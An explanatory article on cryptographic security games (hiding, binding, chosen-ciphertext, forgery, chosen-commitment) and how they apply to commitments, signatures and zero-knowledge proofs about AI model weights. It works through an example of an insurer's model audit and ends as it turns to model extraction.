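# Can attack models from public-key cryptography test commitments and attestations about AI models?

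## What are commitments, attestations and security games?

Cryptography has several tools for making a checkable claim about a file without handing the file over. A commitment is a short value that fixes a hidden message, so that its owner can later reveal the message or prove something about it. An attestation is a digitally signed statement. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Cryptographers devised these tools for messages and keys, but the weights of an AI model (the numbers, set by training, that determine its answers) are also a file. Researchers and companies have begun to commit to models, sign them and prove things about them.

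The need for commitments and attestations arises mostly with closed models, whose weights the developer keeps secret. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists changes a provider could quietly make: use a smaller model when demand is high, store weights at lower precision, reduce the reasoning budget, or return a stored answer to a similar earlier request. Each change saves the provider money, and a customer who sees only the text cannot detect it if it happens rarely enough.

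Cryptographers judge their tools with security games, which are contests between an attacker and a challenger with precise rules for what the attacker may do and what counts as a break. The best-known games come from public-key cryptography, where each user has a public key that anyone may know and a secret key that only that user knows. A trained model is a stranger object than a key, so it helps to know exactly what the games require before applying them to one.

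### The running case

Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) give an example with all the necessary parties in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*. An insurance company, the developer, runs a model that approves or denies claims. An auditor wants to check that the model is accurate on a set of examples the auditor chooses, called the audit set, but the company wants to keep the model to itself for privacy and competitive reasons. Later a customer, the client, submits a claim and wants to know that the audited model decided it, rather than another model the company swapped in.

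The claim under audit is that the model's error on the audit set is at most some public threshold $t$. If the model gives the wrong answer on $k$ of the set's $n$ examples, its error is $k/n$, and it passes if $k/n \leq t$. For example, $t = 0.05$ requires an accuracy of at least 95%.

The company publishes a commitment to its model and proves to the auditor, in zero knowledge, that the committed model has an error of at most $t$ on the audit set. The auditor then certifies the commitment, for instance by signing it. From then on, the company returns each decision with a zero-knowledge proof that the model behind the certified commitment produced it from the client's input. The scheme needs a commitment, a signature and two kinds of proof, each of which can fail in a different way. Whether the company can see the audit set before it commits also matters a great deal, as discussed later.

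### Committing to a weights file

A hash function $H$ turns an input of any length into a short string. SHA3-512 produces a 512-bit string whether the input is a sentence or a weights file of several hundred gigabytes. To commit to a weights file $m$, the developer draws a string $r$ of random bits, computes $c = H(m, r)$ and publishes $c$. To open the commitment, the developer hands over $m$ and $r$, and anyone can recompute the hash and check that it equals $c$. In the insurer's case, the company never opens the commitment and only proves statements about the committed file.

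A commitment is *hiding* if it reveals nothing about the message. This property is defined by a game in which the attacker picks two weights files of the same length. The challenger flips a coin to choose one, commits to it with fresh random bits and gives the attacker the commitment. The attacker then guesses which file was chosen. Blind guessing is right half the time, and the scheme is hiding if no feasible attacker does noticeably better.

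A commitment is *binding* if nobody can open it to a different message. In this game, the attacker creates the commitment itself, outputting one value $c$ and two openings, $(m_0, r_0)$ and $(m_1, r_1)$, with $m_0 \neq m_1$. It wins if both openings are valid. An insurer that won this game could pass the audit with one model and answer customers with another, while every later proof still referred to the same certified value.

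Rotem (2023), in *Topics in Cryptography (CS 355) Lecture #3*, a set of Stanford lecture notes, works out how well an attacker can do against this scheme. Let $r$ and the hash output each have $\lambda$ bits, and let the attacker evaluate the hash function $q$ times. Then

$$\Pr[\text{win hiding}] \leq \frac{1}{2} + \frac{q}{2^\lambda - q}, \qquad \Pr[\text{win binding}] \leq \frac{q^2+1}{2^\lambda}.$$

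With $\lambda = 256$ and $q = 2^{80}$, the attacker beats blind guessing in the hiding game by about $2^{-176}$ and wins the binding game with probability about $2^{-96}$. Binding is weaker because the attacker can break it if any two of its $q$ outputs match, whereas to break hiding it must guess the one string $r$ that the challenger drew.

These bounds assume an idealised hash function. In a security game, an oracle is a service that the attacker can query without seeing how it works. Rotem's proof treats $H$ as a *random* oracle, a function picked at random that everyone can use only by submitting inputs and reading outputs. Real hash functions differ because their code is public. Replacing the oracle with SHA-3 is therefore a heuristic step, and Rotem notes that cryptographers have built (contrived) schemes that are secure with a random oracle but insecure with every concrete hash function.

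The random bits $r$ keep the message $m$ hidden even when it is easy to guess. Lecture slides from NTNU, the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, compare the bare hash $H(m)$ with $H(m, r)$. Both are binding if nobody can find two inputs with the same hash, but the bare hash hides $m$ only if $m$ is unpredictable. If the insurer had taken one of a dozen openly published models, a bystander could identify it from the bare hash by hashing all twelve and seeing which one matched. With $H(m, r)$, the bystander would have to guess the random bits too.

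Even with random bits, hiding does not follow from collision resistance (the infeasibility of finding two inputs with one hash). The online chapter *Commitment Schemes* points out that a collision-resistant hash function could still include the first bit of the message in its output. The chapter also states that no commitment can be both hiding and binding against an attacker with unlimited computing power. If $c$ carries no information about the message, then an opening of $c$ must exist for every other message too, and an unlimited attacker would find one. For a hashed weights file, binding is the property such an attacker could break. There are far more possible files than 512-bit strings, so many files share each hash, and binding holds only because finding a second one is infeasible.

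AI developers already publish hash commitments in bulk, though the large public example concerns software bugs rather than model weights. Anthropic (2026) keeps a ledger of security vulnerabilities that its Claude models have found in open-source software, with 7,349 entries as of 2 November 2026. Before the software's maintainers are told of a bug, its entry shows a hash and a date. The details follow in stages, and once the disclosure period is over, anyone can download the underlying document and recompute its hash. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says the document contains the bug's identifier, description, technical details and steps to reproduce it, along with the hash of a working demonstration. The list of fields includes no separate random value, so hiding depends on how hard the rest is to guess. Guessing pages of technical prose about an unknown bug is probably very hard,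 but guessing a short yes-or-no statement would be trivial. The hash also doesn't prove when the commitment was made. The ledger's "date committed" comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day on which the hash was computed or first listed, so proving that a commitment existed at a given time requires someone independent to have seen it by then.

### Signing a statement

Unlike a commitment, a digital signature shows who made it. The signer generates a matching pair of keys, publishes the public one and uses the secret one to compute a signature on a message. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the message. An attestation about a model is a signature on a statement about the model, its training or the machine running it.

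The simplest statement identifies the files that make up a model. OpenSSF (2025), a foundation for the security of open-source software, describes a format that lists every file in a model's bundle, from weights to configuration and datasets, with its hash, and signs the whole list once. If someone alters a file, its hash no longer matches the list, and if they alter the list, the signature fails. NVIDIA signs models in this format just before it publishes them in its catalogue. Sharif proposes that signatures cover much more, in an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force that has no standing as a standard. The proposal calls for signed attestations of the training data, the weights in full and compressed form, the deployment (by tying a signing key to one running model), and every output.

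A valid signature establishes that the holder of a key signed certain bytes. It does not establish that their content is true, which is the main question for the longer items on Sharif's list. Song points out that if the provider signs a receipt with each answer stating that the advertised model produced it, the receipt comes from the party whose cheating the client wants to detect. The insurer's own signature might give a customer evidence to use in court, but it would give no new reason to believe the statement. The auditor's signature on the commitment is better because the auditor has checked something, though what the auditor could check without seeing the model depends on the proof.

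### Proving without showing

Ordinary proofs reveal more than the truth of the statement being proved. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989) gives the example of a Hamiltonian tour, a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to its start. Showing someone the route proves that the network has one, but it also reveals the route itself. The paper defines zero-knowledge proofs as those that convey nothing beyond the correctness of the statement.

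A prover and a verifier both know the statement, but only the prover knows the witness, which is the evidence that the statement is true. When the insurer proves its claim to the auditor, the statement consists of the commitment $c$, the audit set and the threshold $t$. The witness consists of the weights file $m$ and the random bits $r$. The insurer must prove that $H(m,r) = c$ and that the model $m$ errs on at most a fraction $t$ of the audit set. Such a proof system needs the following properties.

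- **Completeness.** If the statement is true and both sides follow the rules, the verifier accepts.
- **Soundness.** A cheating prover cannot get a false statement accepted, except with tiny probability.
- **Zero knowledge.** The verifier learns nothing except that the statement is true. The usual way to make this precise is a simulator: a program that never sees the witness and yet produces conversations that look just like the real ones. Whatever the verifier could extract from the real conversation, it could have got from the simulator at home.

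*The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, the conference version of the same work by Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, already treats soundness as probabilistic. It allows the verifier of an $n$-bit statement to be wrongly convinced with a small probability, such as $1/2^n$. For proofs about hashed models, plain soundness is not enough. Countless files share each hash, so some file that hashes to $c$ and scores well on the audit set almost certainly exists, whatever the insurer committed to. Proving that such a file exists therefore shows nothing about the insurer's model. For this reason, Luck and colleagues require knowledge soundness, which means that if the verifier accepts, the prover must hold a valid witness. Together with binding, this ensures that the proof is about the one model the insurer has.

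Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson showed in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* that, if secure encryption exists, every statement in the class NP has a zero-knowledge proof. NP contains the statements that a computer can check quickly once it has the right evidence. A claim about how a given model scores on a given audit set is in NP, because anyone who has the weights can run the model and calculate the score. Claims that a model was produced by a specified training procedure on committed data, or that it gave a particular answer to a particular input, are also in NP. The claim that a model is fair is not in NP until someone defines fairness as something a computer can calculate.

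The obstacle was always proving time, which is now falling fast. *Sable* (2026) compares several systems by proving time per parameter and token (a token is a word or piece of a word). The older system zkLLM takes 30.2 picoseconds on a model with 13 billion parameters, or about 0.4 seconds per token. Sable takes between 0.48 and 0.75 picoseconds on a model with 32 billion parameters, or roughly 15 to 24 milliseconds per token, partly because it runs on a faster chip. The two systems also prove different things. zkLLM hides the weights, but Sable is not zero-knowledge, so an insurer with a secret model could not use it as it stands. Full zero-knowledge proofs for production-size models remain slow. According to Song, the most efficient one then known took 71 to 93 times as long, per chip, as a commercial server needs to read in the prompt.

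Song's own system sets specific requirements for both security properties. For soundness, a malicious provider that makes up to $2^{64}$ attempts at the proof's random challenge may have a probability of at most $2^{-40}$ of getting a false statement accepted over the whole life of the service. The definition of a false statement involves some tolerances. For zero knowledge, the simulator gets the request, the visible response, the usage counts that the provider reports anyway and some public limits on size. It must not have access to the weights, the number of layers, the hidden instructions or the hidden reasoning. Neither the time at which a proof arrives nor whether it appears at all may depend on this hidden information.

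### Powers, goal and advantage

The hiding and binding contests above are security games. In *Relations Among Notions of Security for Public-Key Encryption Schemes*, Bellare, Desai and colleagues (1998) organise such games by considering the attacker's goal and the attacker's powers separately, then pairing one with the other to get each definition. They credit this approach to Moni Naor. The attacker's advantage measures how much better it does than blind guessing. A scheme is secure in the sense of a game if every attacker that runs in a feasible time (polynomial in the length of the keys) has a negligible advantage, meaning one that eventually shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in that length.

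The chosen-ciphertext game is the classic example of an attacker with a lot of power and a modest goal. Suppose customers encrypt their claims under the insurer's public key before sending them. The insurer's server decrypts whatever arrives and responds with a decision or an error message, so a stranger who sends odd ciphertexts may learn something about how they decrypt. The game goes further and gives the attacker full decryptions. It runs as follows.

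1. The challenger generates a key pair and gives the attacker the public key.
2. The attacker may submit ciphertexts of its choice to a decryption oracle, which returns their contents.
3. The attacker names two messages of equal length, $x_0$ and $x_1$.
4. The challenger flips a coin $b$, encrypts $x_b$ and returns the result $y$, the challenge.
5. The attacker may go on using the oracle, now with $y$ in hand, on any ciphertext except $y$ itself.
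6. The attacker outputs a guess $b'$ and wins if $b' = b$.

The attacker's advantage is $2 \cdot \Pr[b' = b] - 1$, which is 0 for an attacker who guesses at random and 1 for one who is always right.

The attacker may have any ciphertext decrypted except $y$, the one it is being challenged on. LibreTexts' *Defining CCA Security* explains both the access and the exception. The definition allows all other decryptions because nobody can foresee what partial information about decryption a real system will leak. It excludes $y$ because an attacker who could have $y$ decrypted would win against any scheme, so no scheme could meet the definition. The exception covers only $y$ itself, so an attacker that manages to alter $y$ slightly, into a different ciphertext with related contents, may have the altered version decrypted and use the result to infer what $y$ contains. Encryption that allows such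 alterations is called malleable, and it is not secure under this definition.

Leaving out step 5 gives the older, non-adaptive game, called CCA1 or the lunchtime attack, in which the attacker can query the oracle only until the challenge arrives. The full game is called CCA2. Queries before the challenge help the attacker choose $x_0$ and $x_1$ well, whereas queries after it can depend on $y$. Phan and Pointcheval (2004), in *On the Security Notions for Public-Key Encryption Schemes*, proved that neither kind of query can replace the other. Assuming that CCA2-secure encryption exists, they construct, for any numbers $m$ and $n$, a scheme that an attacker can break with $m+1$ queries before the challenge and $n+1$ after it. An attacker limited to $m$ queries before the challenge or to $n$ after it cannot break the scheme, however many it makes in the other phase. Anyone who uses the game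 for another purpose therefore has to specify when the attacker gets its queries as well as how many.

All this seemed academic until Bleichenbacher showed that RSA PKCS #1, a widely used encryption format, is insecure even in the lunchtime game, and described a popular protocol in which the weakness did real harm. According to Khurana and Waters (2021), in *On the CCA Compatibility of Public-Key Infrastructure*, chosen-ciphertext security then became the standard requirement for encryption that has to withstand active attackers. Their construction relies on commitments with an analogous property.

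### Forgery, and the ladder of breaks

The corresponding game for signatures is older. Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest (1988), in *A Digital Signature Scheme Secure Against Adaptive Chosen-Message Attacks*, complained that people called signature schemes secure without saying against what. They defined both the kinds of attack an adversary can make and what counts as breaking a scheme.

The least powerful attacker knows only the public key. A stronger one has also seen signatures on messages it did not choose. An even stronger one submits a list of messages for signing, chosen either before or after it learns the public key. The strongest uses the signer as an oracle and chooses each message after seeing all the previous signatures, which is the adaptive chosen-message attack of the title. Goldwasser and colleagues defend this attack as realistic with the example of a notary, who signs more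 or less whatever people bring in. An auditor who certifies commitments for many developers is in much the same position, since each developer decides what the auditor will sign.

They divide the attacker's goals into four kinds of break, ordered from most to least severe, and give an example of each in their survey of earlier schemes.

| Break | What the attacker obtains | A scheme that fell this way | What the attacker needed |
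|---|---|---|---|
| Total break (key recovery) | The secret key | Rabin, 1979 | Signatures on messages chosen after seeing the public key |
| Universal forgery | An efficient way to sign any message, with or without the key | Ong–Schnorr–Shamir, 1984 | The public key |
| Selective forgery | A signature on one message picked in advance | RSA in its plain form, 1978 | Signatures on other messages chosen after seeing the public key |
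| Existential forgery | A signature on at least one new message, possibly gibberish | Diffie and Hellman's original design, 1976 | The public key |

In the modern forgery game, the attacker receives the public key, obtains signatures on as many messages as it likes, and wins if it outputs a valid signature on any other message. The message must be new because repeating a signature the real signer made is not forgery. The game combines the strongest attacker with the mildest break. The attacker's advantage is its probability of winning, since blind guessing almost never succeeds. NIST, the US standards institute, names security in this game as its target in a call for new signature schemes.

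The Ong–Schnorr–Shamir scheme, in the second row of the table, had a correct proof that recovering the secret key is as hard as factoring large numbers, even for an attacker with adaptive access to the signer. Pollard nevertheless found a practical way to sign any message using only the public key, without learning the secret one. A test that checked only whether attackers could recover the secret key would have passed a scheme that was useless for signatures. Similarly, the insurer's customers couldn't rely on the auditor's signature if someone could forge it, even if the auditor's key was still safe.

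### What a game can settle

One feasible attacker that follows the game's rules and has more than a negligible advantage is enough to refute the claim that the scheme is secure in the sense of that game, no matter how many others have failed.

Failure to win counts for much less than a win, because it shows only that certain people with certain methods did not succeed. Shamir proposed a signature scheme in 1978, and Tulpan did not show until 1984 that anyone with the public key could forge its signatures at every practical setting. Such evidence does accumulate, and cryptographers rely on it heavily in practice. For encryption schemes, NIST asks how well a submission *appears* to provide the required security and does not require a proof.

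Cryptographers get further than that with a reduction, which is a proof that anyone who breaks the scheme could also solve some problem assumed to be hard. The reduction for the hash commitment is very short. Suppose an algorithm wins the binding game. Its output contains two different pairs, $(m_0, r_0)$ and $(m_1, r_1)$, with the same hash, which is a collision in $H$. So if finding collisions is infeasible, breaking the binding property is too. The argument doesn't depend on how the attacker works, so it also covers attacks that no one has invented yet. Rotem gives a reduction of the same form for Pedersen's commitment, with discrete logarithms in place of hash collisions.

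The assurance is conditional. The hardness assumption is unproved, and if it is false, the reduction is still a correct theorem but no longer gives any assurance. The assurance also covers only attackers with the powers that the game allows, as the Rabin scheme in the first row of the table shows. Its reduction shows that anyone who can forge a signature on a chosen message can factor the signer's public number, a product of two large primes. This guarantee holds as long as the attacker sees only signatures on messages it did not choose. An attacker who can choose the messages can recover the secret key, because the reduction turns any source of signatures on chosen messages into a way of factoring, including an honest signer who answers requests.

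Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a signature scheme can be provably as hard to forge as factoring and still resist an attacker who chooses messages for the signer to sign. Cryptographers had for some years thought this impossible. The scheme is randomised, and the signer has two public numbers. Any general method of forging signatures would factor one of these numbers, but the real signer's signatures don't help an attacker factor either.

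## Who is the attacker when a developer makes a claim about its own model?

In the chosen-ciphertext and forgery games, the attacker is an outsider without the secret key, and the key's owner is assumed to be honest. When a developer makes a claim about its own model, the developer is the party most likely to cheat. It already has the weights, the random bits used in the commitment and its own signing key, so it has no secret left to recover. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) note in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that organisations quite often claim to run one program when they are running, or are suspected of running, another.

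The insurer's case involves both outside and inside attackers. A rival who wants the weights and a stranger who wants to read customers' claims are outsiders, while an insurer that deploys a cheaper model after the audit is an insider. The insurer can also be both at once, because it is an insider with respect to its own key but an outsider with respect to the auditor's key, which it would need to fake a certificate. Before borrowing a security game, one therefore has to ask whose secret is at stake and who has a reason to lie.

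The table compares six games on this basis. It leaves out the hash function, which some proofs treat as a random oracle that everyone can query.

| Game | Attacker | Secret from the attacker | Oracle | Winning condition | Counterpart in a claim about a model | What a pass leaves untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key recovery | Outsider with the public key | The secret key | None, a signer or a decryption service, depending on the version | Outputs the secret key | Someone obtains the auditor's signing key or, by analogy, the weights | Forgery or decryption without the key; the owner's honesty |
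| Chosen-ciphertext | Outsider with the public key | The secret key, and which of two messages the ciphertext contains | Decrypts anything except the challenge | Identifies the message noticeably more than half the time | A stranger reads the encrypted claims that customers send | Everything about the model that decides the claims |
| Chosen-message forgery | Outsider with the public key | The signing key | Signs messages of the attacker's choice | Outputs a valid signature on a message the owner never signed | The insurer fakes the auditor's certificate | Whether the signed statements are true |
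| Hiding | Anyone who sees the commitment | The random bits, and which of two messages is inside | None | Identifies the message noticeably more than half the time | An auditor, customer or rival learns about the weights from the commitment | Leaks through proofs and the model's answers; related commitments by rivals |
| Binding | The committer | Nothing | None | Opens one commitment to two different messages | The insurer passes the audit with one model and answers customers with another | Whether the committed model is any good |
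| Soundness | The prover | Only the verifier's future random choices | None | Gets a false statement accepted | The insurer "proves" an error of at most $t$ for a model that does worse | Whether the statement is the one people care about |

The binding and soundness games are the only ones in which the attacker holds all the developer's secrets, so only they test the developer's honesty. An insurer could lie about its model even if its encryption and signatures passed every other test in the table. The games for outsiders still apply when the threat is an outsider, as with model extraction (recovering the weights from answers to queries) or attempts to remove or fake a watermark in AI output.

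### A false statement with a valid signature

Suppose the insurer's model gets 12% of the audit set wrong, but the insurer signs the statement "our error is at most 5%" with its own key. This is not a forgery, because the key's owner signed the statement, and the security proof of the signature scheme is still valid.

A better signature scheme would not stop a developer from signing false claims about its own model. *BUFFing signature schemes beyond unforgeability and the case of post-quantum signatures* (Cremers, Düzlü and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual definition of correctness, which requires the owner's signature on every message in the scheme's message space to verify, except with negligible probability. That space includes false statements, so a scheme that rejected them would be incorrect. The scheme also could not detect them, because the verification algorithm receives a key,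 a message and a signature but no model.

In some signature games, the signer is the attacker. The forgery game assumes that the owner generated the key pair honestly, and Cremers and colleagues study what can go wrong when the owner doesn't. In their game for *message-bound signatures*, the attacker outputs a public key, one signature and two different messages, and wins if the signature is valid for both messages. This is the binding game with a signature in place of the commitment. An insurer that won this game could show customers a signed statement that its error is at most 5%, and later tell a court that the statement it signed said 15%. The widely used DSA and ECDSA schemes do not prevent this.

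In another game, which tests *exclusive ownership*, the attacker wins by producing a signature that is valid under two different public keys. Let's Encrypt, which issues security certificates to websites automatically, had a vulnerability in an early version of its protocol because the RSA signatures it used lacked this property. An attacker could claim a website owner's existing signature as its own and obtain a valid certificate for that site.

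Cremers and colleagues prove that a scheme can resist forgery and still lack these properties. They examined six candidates in NIST's competition for signatures that withstand quantum computers, and could prove all the properties they studied for only two, Dilithium and Picnic. In their repair, which adds little overhead, the signer hashes the message together with its public key, signs the hash and attaches the hash to the signature. But all these games depend only on keys, messages and signatures, so an insurer that signs one false statement with one honestly generated key wins none of them.

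### Schemes that treat the developer as the attacker

A regulator can close part of this gap by checking the model before signing a commitment to it. In *MPC-Friendly Commitments for Publicly Verifiable Covert Security* (2021), a service provider commits to its model. The provider and a regulatory agency then run a secure multi-party computation, which is a joint calculation on inputs that the parties keep private. The agency checks that the model meets a requirement such as fairness and that the commitment contains this same model. If so, it signs the commitment. To cheat, the provider must then get a false result through the joint calculation, open the commitment to another model, or forge the agency's signature. The forgery game is useful here because the signing key belongs to the agency rather than the provider.

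*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) defines soundness specifically against a provider that runs a different model. The paper starts with an idealised scheme in which the verifier can look up any parameter of the correct model and any step of the provider's computation. It then replaces this access with vector commitments, which fix a long list of values and let the committer open them one at a time. If a cheating provider gets past the idealised scheme with probability at most $\varepsilon$, it gets past the real one with probability at most $\varepsilon$ plus a negligible amount. The commitments therefore add almost no risk, and soundness depends mainly on $\varepsilon$. The theorem states $\varepsilon$ for substitute models drawn from a specified distribution and queries drawn from another, so it doesn't cover a provider that picks some other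 kind of substitute.

Claims about training need a different soundness game. *ZKBoost* (2026) covers XGBoost, a popular method that builds a model from many decision trees. It requires a prover whose proof is accepted to know a dataset and a model that the training algorithm produces from it. An insurer that never ran the algorithm would have to break soundness to pass, but one that ran it faithfully on unrepresentative records would be proving a true statement, so its customers would need another reason to trust the records.

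These protocols also have to protect the developer from the people checking it. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a system for proofs about the training of language models, the auditor is entitled to a single value and must learn nothing about the weights, the intermediate calculations or the training data. The paper reduces this requirement to the hiding property of its commitments, with the auditor as the attacker. The commitments need random blinding values for the same reason that a hash commitment needs random bits. A row of weights stored at low precision can take relatively few values, so without them an auditor might guess the row.

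The hiding game also involves only one commitment, whereas a customer may collect proofs about the same model for years. If every proof reveals a few more positions of a fixed commitment, all of them will eventually be revealed. Song concludes that a provider offering an unlimited number of proofs must either never make those positions public or use a commitment that it can randomise again. Song's system keeps the positions hidden by checking them inside the zero-knowledge proof.

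### The rival who commits to something related

A commitment scheme can be both hiding and binding and still allow one kind of cheating. *Concurrent Non-malleable Commitments from Any One-way Function* (Lin, Pass and Venkitasubramaniam, 2008) gives the example of bidding for a contract. A company commits to a bid of $v$, and a rival who sees the commitment manages to commit to $v-1$ without knowing $v$. This doesn't break hiding, because the rival has learned nothing about the bid, or binding, because each commitment still opens to only one value. According to the paper, many well-known commitment schemes allow this. A scheme is *non-malleable* if nobody can turn a commitment to one value into a commitment to a related value.

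Public registries of models would give rivals access to developers' commitments. *ERC-7992* (Aryaethn, 2025) proposes a registry for the Ethereum blockchain that would assign an identifier to each model commitment and let programs check proofs about the model's answers. Suppose a developer registers a commitment to an unreleased model. A rival uses it to derive a commitment to the same weights, or slightly altered ones, and registers the new commitment under its own name. When the developer later opens its commitment to show that it had the model by a certain date, the rival uses the published opening to open its own. The record would then suggest that two companies had independently developed nearly the same model. The rival would gain much less against the insurer, which never opens its commitment, because the rival would still have to prove statements about weights it does not have.

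In *Adaptive Hardness and Composable Security in the Plain Model from Standard Assumptions* (2010), Canetti, Lin and Pass define a game that covers such rivals and more. They call it a chosen-commitment attack, after the chosen-ciphertext attack, and it is the closest existing adaptation of that attack to commitments. Each commitment carries a tag that identifies the committer. The game runs as follows.

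1. The attacker may hold any number of sessions with a *decommitment oracle*. In each session it picks a tag and makes a commitment under that tag, with the oracle as the receiver. If the commitment is valid, the oracle returns an opening of it; otherwise it returns an error.
2. The attacker names two messages of equal length, $v_0$ and $v_1$, and a tag $id$.
3. The challenger flips a coin $b$ and commits to $v_b$ under $id$.
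4. The attacker may go on using the oracle.
5. The attacker outputs a guess $b'$ and wins if $b' = b$. The attempt is void if it ever gave the oracle a commitment under the tag $id$.

The scheme is secure if no feasible attacker does noticeably better than guessing. Since a commitment may have several valid openings, there may be several oracles, and the definition requires the scheme to be secure with at least one of them.

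The exception in the last step is broader than the one for encryption, which excludes only the challenge ciphertext. Here the attacker can't submit anything under the challenge's tag but may submit anything under other tags, including a direct copy of the challenge. The published version of the paper by Canetti and colleagues describes the aim as tying the committer's identity to the committed value, so that nobody can turn a commitment into a related one with a different identity. A developer's public signing key could serve as the tag. *On Non-uniform Security for Black-box Non-Interactive CCA Commitments* (Garg, Khurana and colleagues, 2022) mentions the standard way of doing this, in which the committer also signs the commitment with the matching secret key. To use the developer's tag, a rival would then have to forge a signature.

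#### Why the oracle may be inefficient

In the encryption game, the challenger can run the decryption oracle because it generated the secret key. Ordinary commitments have no such master key. As Garg and colleagues explain, a single-message commitment without trusted set-up has no trapdoor for easily opening other people's commitments, so the oracle has to find the contents by a computation that is infeasible for everyone else. This is acceptable because nobody has to build the oracle, which exists only in the definition as a generous upper bound on what an attacker might learn from other commitments.

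The helper's inefficiency makes security much harder to prove. Ordinary hiding holds only against attackers limited to feasible computation, and an attacker with an unlimited helper exceeds that limit. Canetti and colleagues therefore have to show that the attacker's queries can be answered in a feasible amount of time without the helper.

Their scheme makes this possible by having the committer follow its commitment with a long series of short proofs about the contents. In the security argument, a simulator runs the attacker, rewinds it to the middle of one proof and sends it a different challenge. The attacker's answers to the two challenges reveal the committed value, which the simulator can return as the oracle would.

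Rewinding is risky, however, because the attacker may respond by requesting new messages from the honest committer, and those could expose the hidden value. The order of the messages therefore depends on the tag, which guarantees that a commitment under any other tag contains *safe points*, from which the simulator can rewind without endangering that value. One safe point per commitment would be enough to prove non-malleability. But in the stronger game, the attacker expects each answer immediately and can start new queries inside unfinished ones, so the rewinding could multiply exponentially. Canetti and colleagues solve this by providing about $n^\varepsilon$ safe points, where $n$ is the security parameter and $\varepsilon$ is any positive constant, so that at least one has few enough queries nested inside it.

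The construction assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute and infeasible to invert. It is also robust, meaning that access to the oracle does not help an attacker break any other protocol with a constant number of rounds. Robustness would matter for a model commitment because it is always used alongside proofs and signatures.

#### From the game to non-malleability

A scheme that is secure in this game must be non-malleable. If a rival could turn any commitment to $v$ under the developer's tag into a commitment to $v-1$ under its own, it could name $v_0 = 10$ and $v_1 = 20$, derive a commitment from the challenge and submit it to the oracle. The oracle would return 9 or 19, which would reveal the coin toss. The rival would then win the game, which no feasible attacker can do if the scheme is secure. The same argument works for any relation between the two values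 that lets the attacker tell the cases apart. Concurrent non-malleability, where the attacker sees and makes many commitments at once, corresponds to a restricted game in which the attacker gets a single batch of oracle queries after the challenge.

*Non-Malleability vs. CCA-Security* (Broadnax, Fetzer and colleagues, 2017) showed that some of the relations between non-malleability and CCA security for public-key encryption fail for commitments. For encryption, non-malleability against many simultaneous messages is equivalent to security against one batch of decryption queries, but for commitments the equivalence holds in general only if the scheme is non-interactive, meaning that committing takes a single message. A proof that an interactive scheme is non-malleable therefore can't replace an analysis in the chosen-commitment game.

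### Has anyone applied this game to AI models?

Judging by literature searches up to early December 2026, nobody has published an analysis of a commitment scheme for AI models in the chosen-commitment game. Luck and colleagues require only that their model commitment be hiding and binding. *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024) relies on the same two properties when it uses hash commitments to show an auditor that customers' queries are genuine. It treats the underlying proof protocols as black boxes, and its protocol's security reduces to theirs.

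This is a reasonable choice for an audit of one insurer, because the threat is the insurer itself and the chosen-commitment game doesn't test whether a committer is honest about its own model. The game matters when several parties make commitments and someone relies on those commitments being independent.

*Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) probably comes closest to a stronger analysis. It uses a zero-knowledge protocol that realises an *ideal functionality*, meaning that whatever an attacker can do to the real protocol, it could also do if a trusted party carried out the task. But the paper's commitments are additively homomorphic, so anyone can combine commitments to $x$ and $x'$ into a commitment to $x + x'$. *zkLLMPoT* uses this kind of homomorphism to let the auditor combine the commitments to many rows of weights into one. Non-malleability forbids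 deriving one commitment from another, so a homomorphic commitment on its own cannot pass the chosen-commitment game. The surrounding protocol may still be safe, because it can require the prover to show that it knows the committed value, but its safety would need a separate proof.

The size of a model causes another difficulty. Canetti and colleagues define the game for *statistically binding* commitments, which fix a single message even against an attacker with unlimited computing power. Otherwise, the oracle might have no well-defined value to return. Such a commitment must be about as long as its message, or hundreds of gigabytes for a large model, so the short hash of a weights file does not qualify. A developer could instead commit to the 512-bit hash in a statistically binding scheme. The game would then apply to the hash, but the link between the hash and the weights would still depend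 on collision resistance.

A public registry would also need a scheme in which the committer sends only one message, but the number of rounds in Canetti and colleagues' construction grows with the security parameter. Garg and colleagues achieve a single message under stronger assumptions, including hash functions that resist attackers with unlimited time to prepare. A registry meant to last for decades might also need protection from quantum computers. Bitansky, Lin and Shmueli (2022), in *Non-malleable Commitments Against Quantum Attacks*, constructed the first non-malleable commitments with full security against quantum attackers, but these are interactive.

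For hash commitments, Cremers and colleagues assume a related property in addition to collision resistance, which is that the hash function itself is non-malleable. This means that nobody can turn the hash of an unknown input into the hash of a related input. A random oracle has this property as long as the related input is also hard to guess, because nobody can learn an input's hash without knowing the input and submitting it. This gives a heuristic reason to expect that a rival cannot derive a related commitment from $H(m, r)$. It does not rule out copying the commitment exactly.

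Copying is a practical concern when many machines share the work of training or running a model and earn rewards for it. The attacker is a participant that claims to have done work it did not do, so non-malleability does become a test of honesty here. In federated learning, each participant trains a shared model on its own data and sends in an update. *PoFEL* (2023) has participants commit to their models before revealing them and argues that hiding and binding make plagiarism practically impossible. The bidding example shows that those two properties alone are not enough. *PoFEL* may well resist plagiarism in practice, but its argument needs a further assumption about the hash function and some protection against exact copies.

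In *PoCQ* (2026), the system checks the public ledger and flags a commitment as an exact copy if another participant published it first. *A Blockchain-based Platform for Reliable Inference and Training of Large-Scale Models* (2023) builds protection against reuse into the commitment itself. A committee of machines runs the same request, and each machine commits to its result before any machine reveals one. The hash input includes a random value and the machine's address, so another machine can't use the same commitment. The address plays the role of the tag in the chosen-commitment game, although the paper's argument is informal and doesn't include an oracle.

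## Can a key-recovery game test whether committed weights stay secret?

A rival who cannot copy or alter a developer's commitment can still send the model questions and study its answers. Using those answers to recover the weights, or an equivalent set, is called model extraction. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, argued that model extraction is really an old cryptographic problem.

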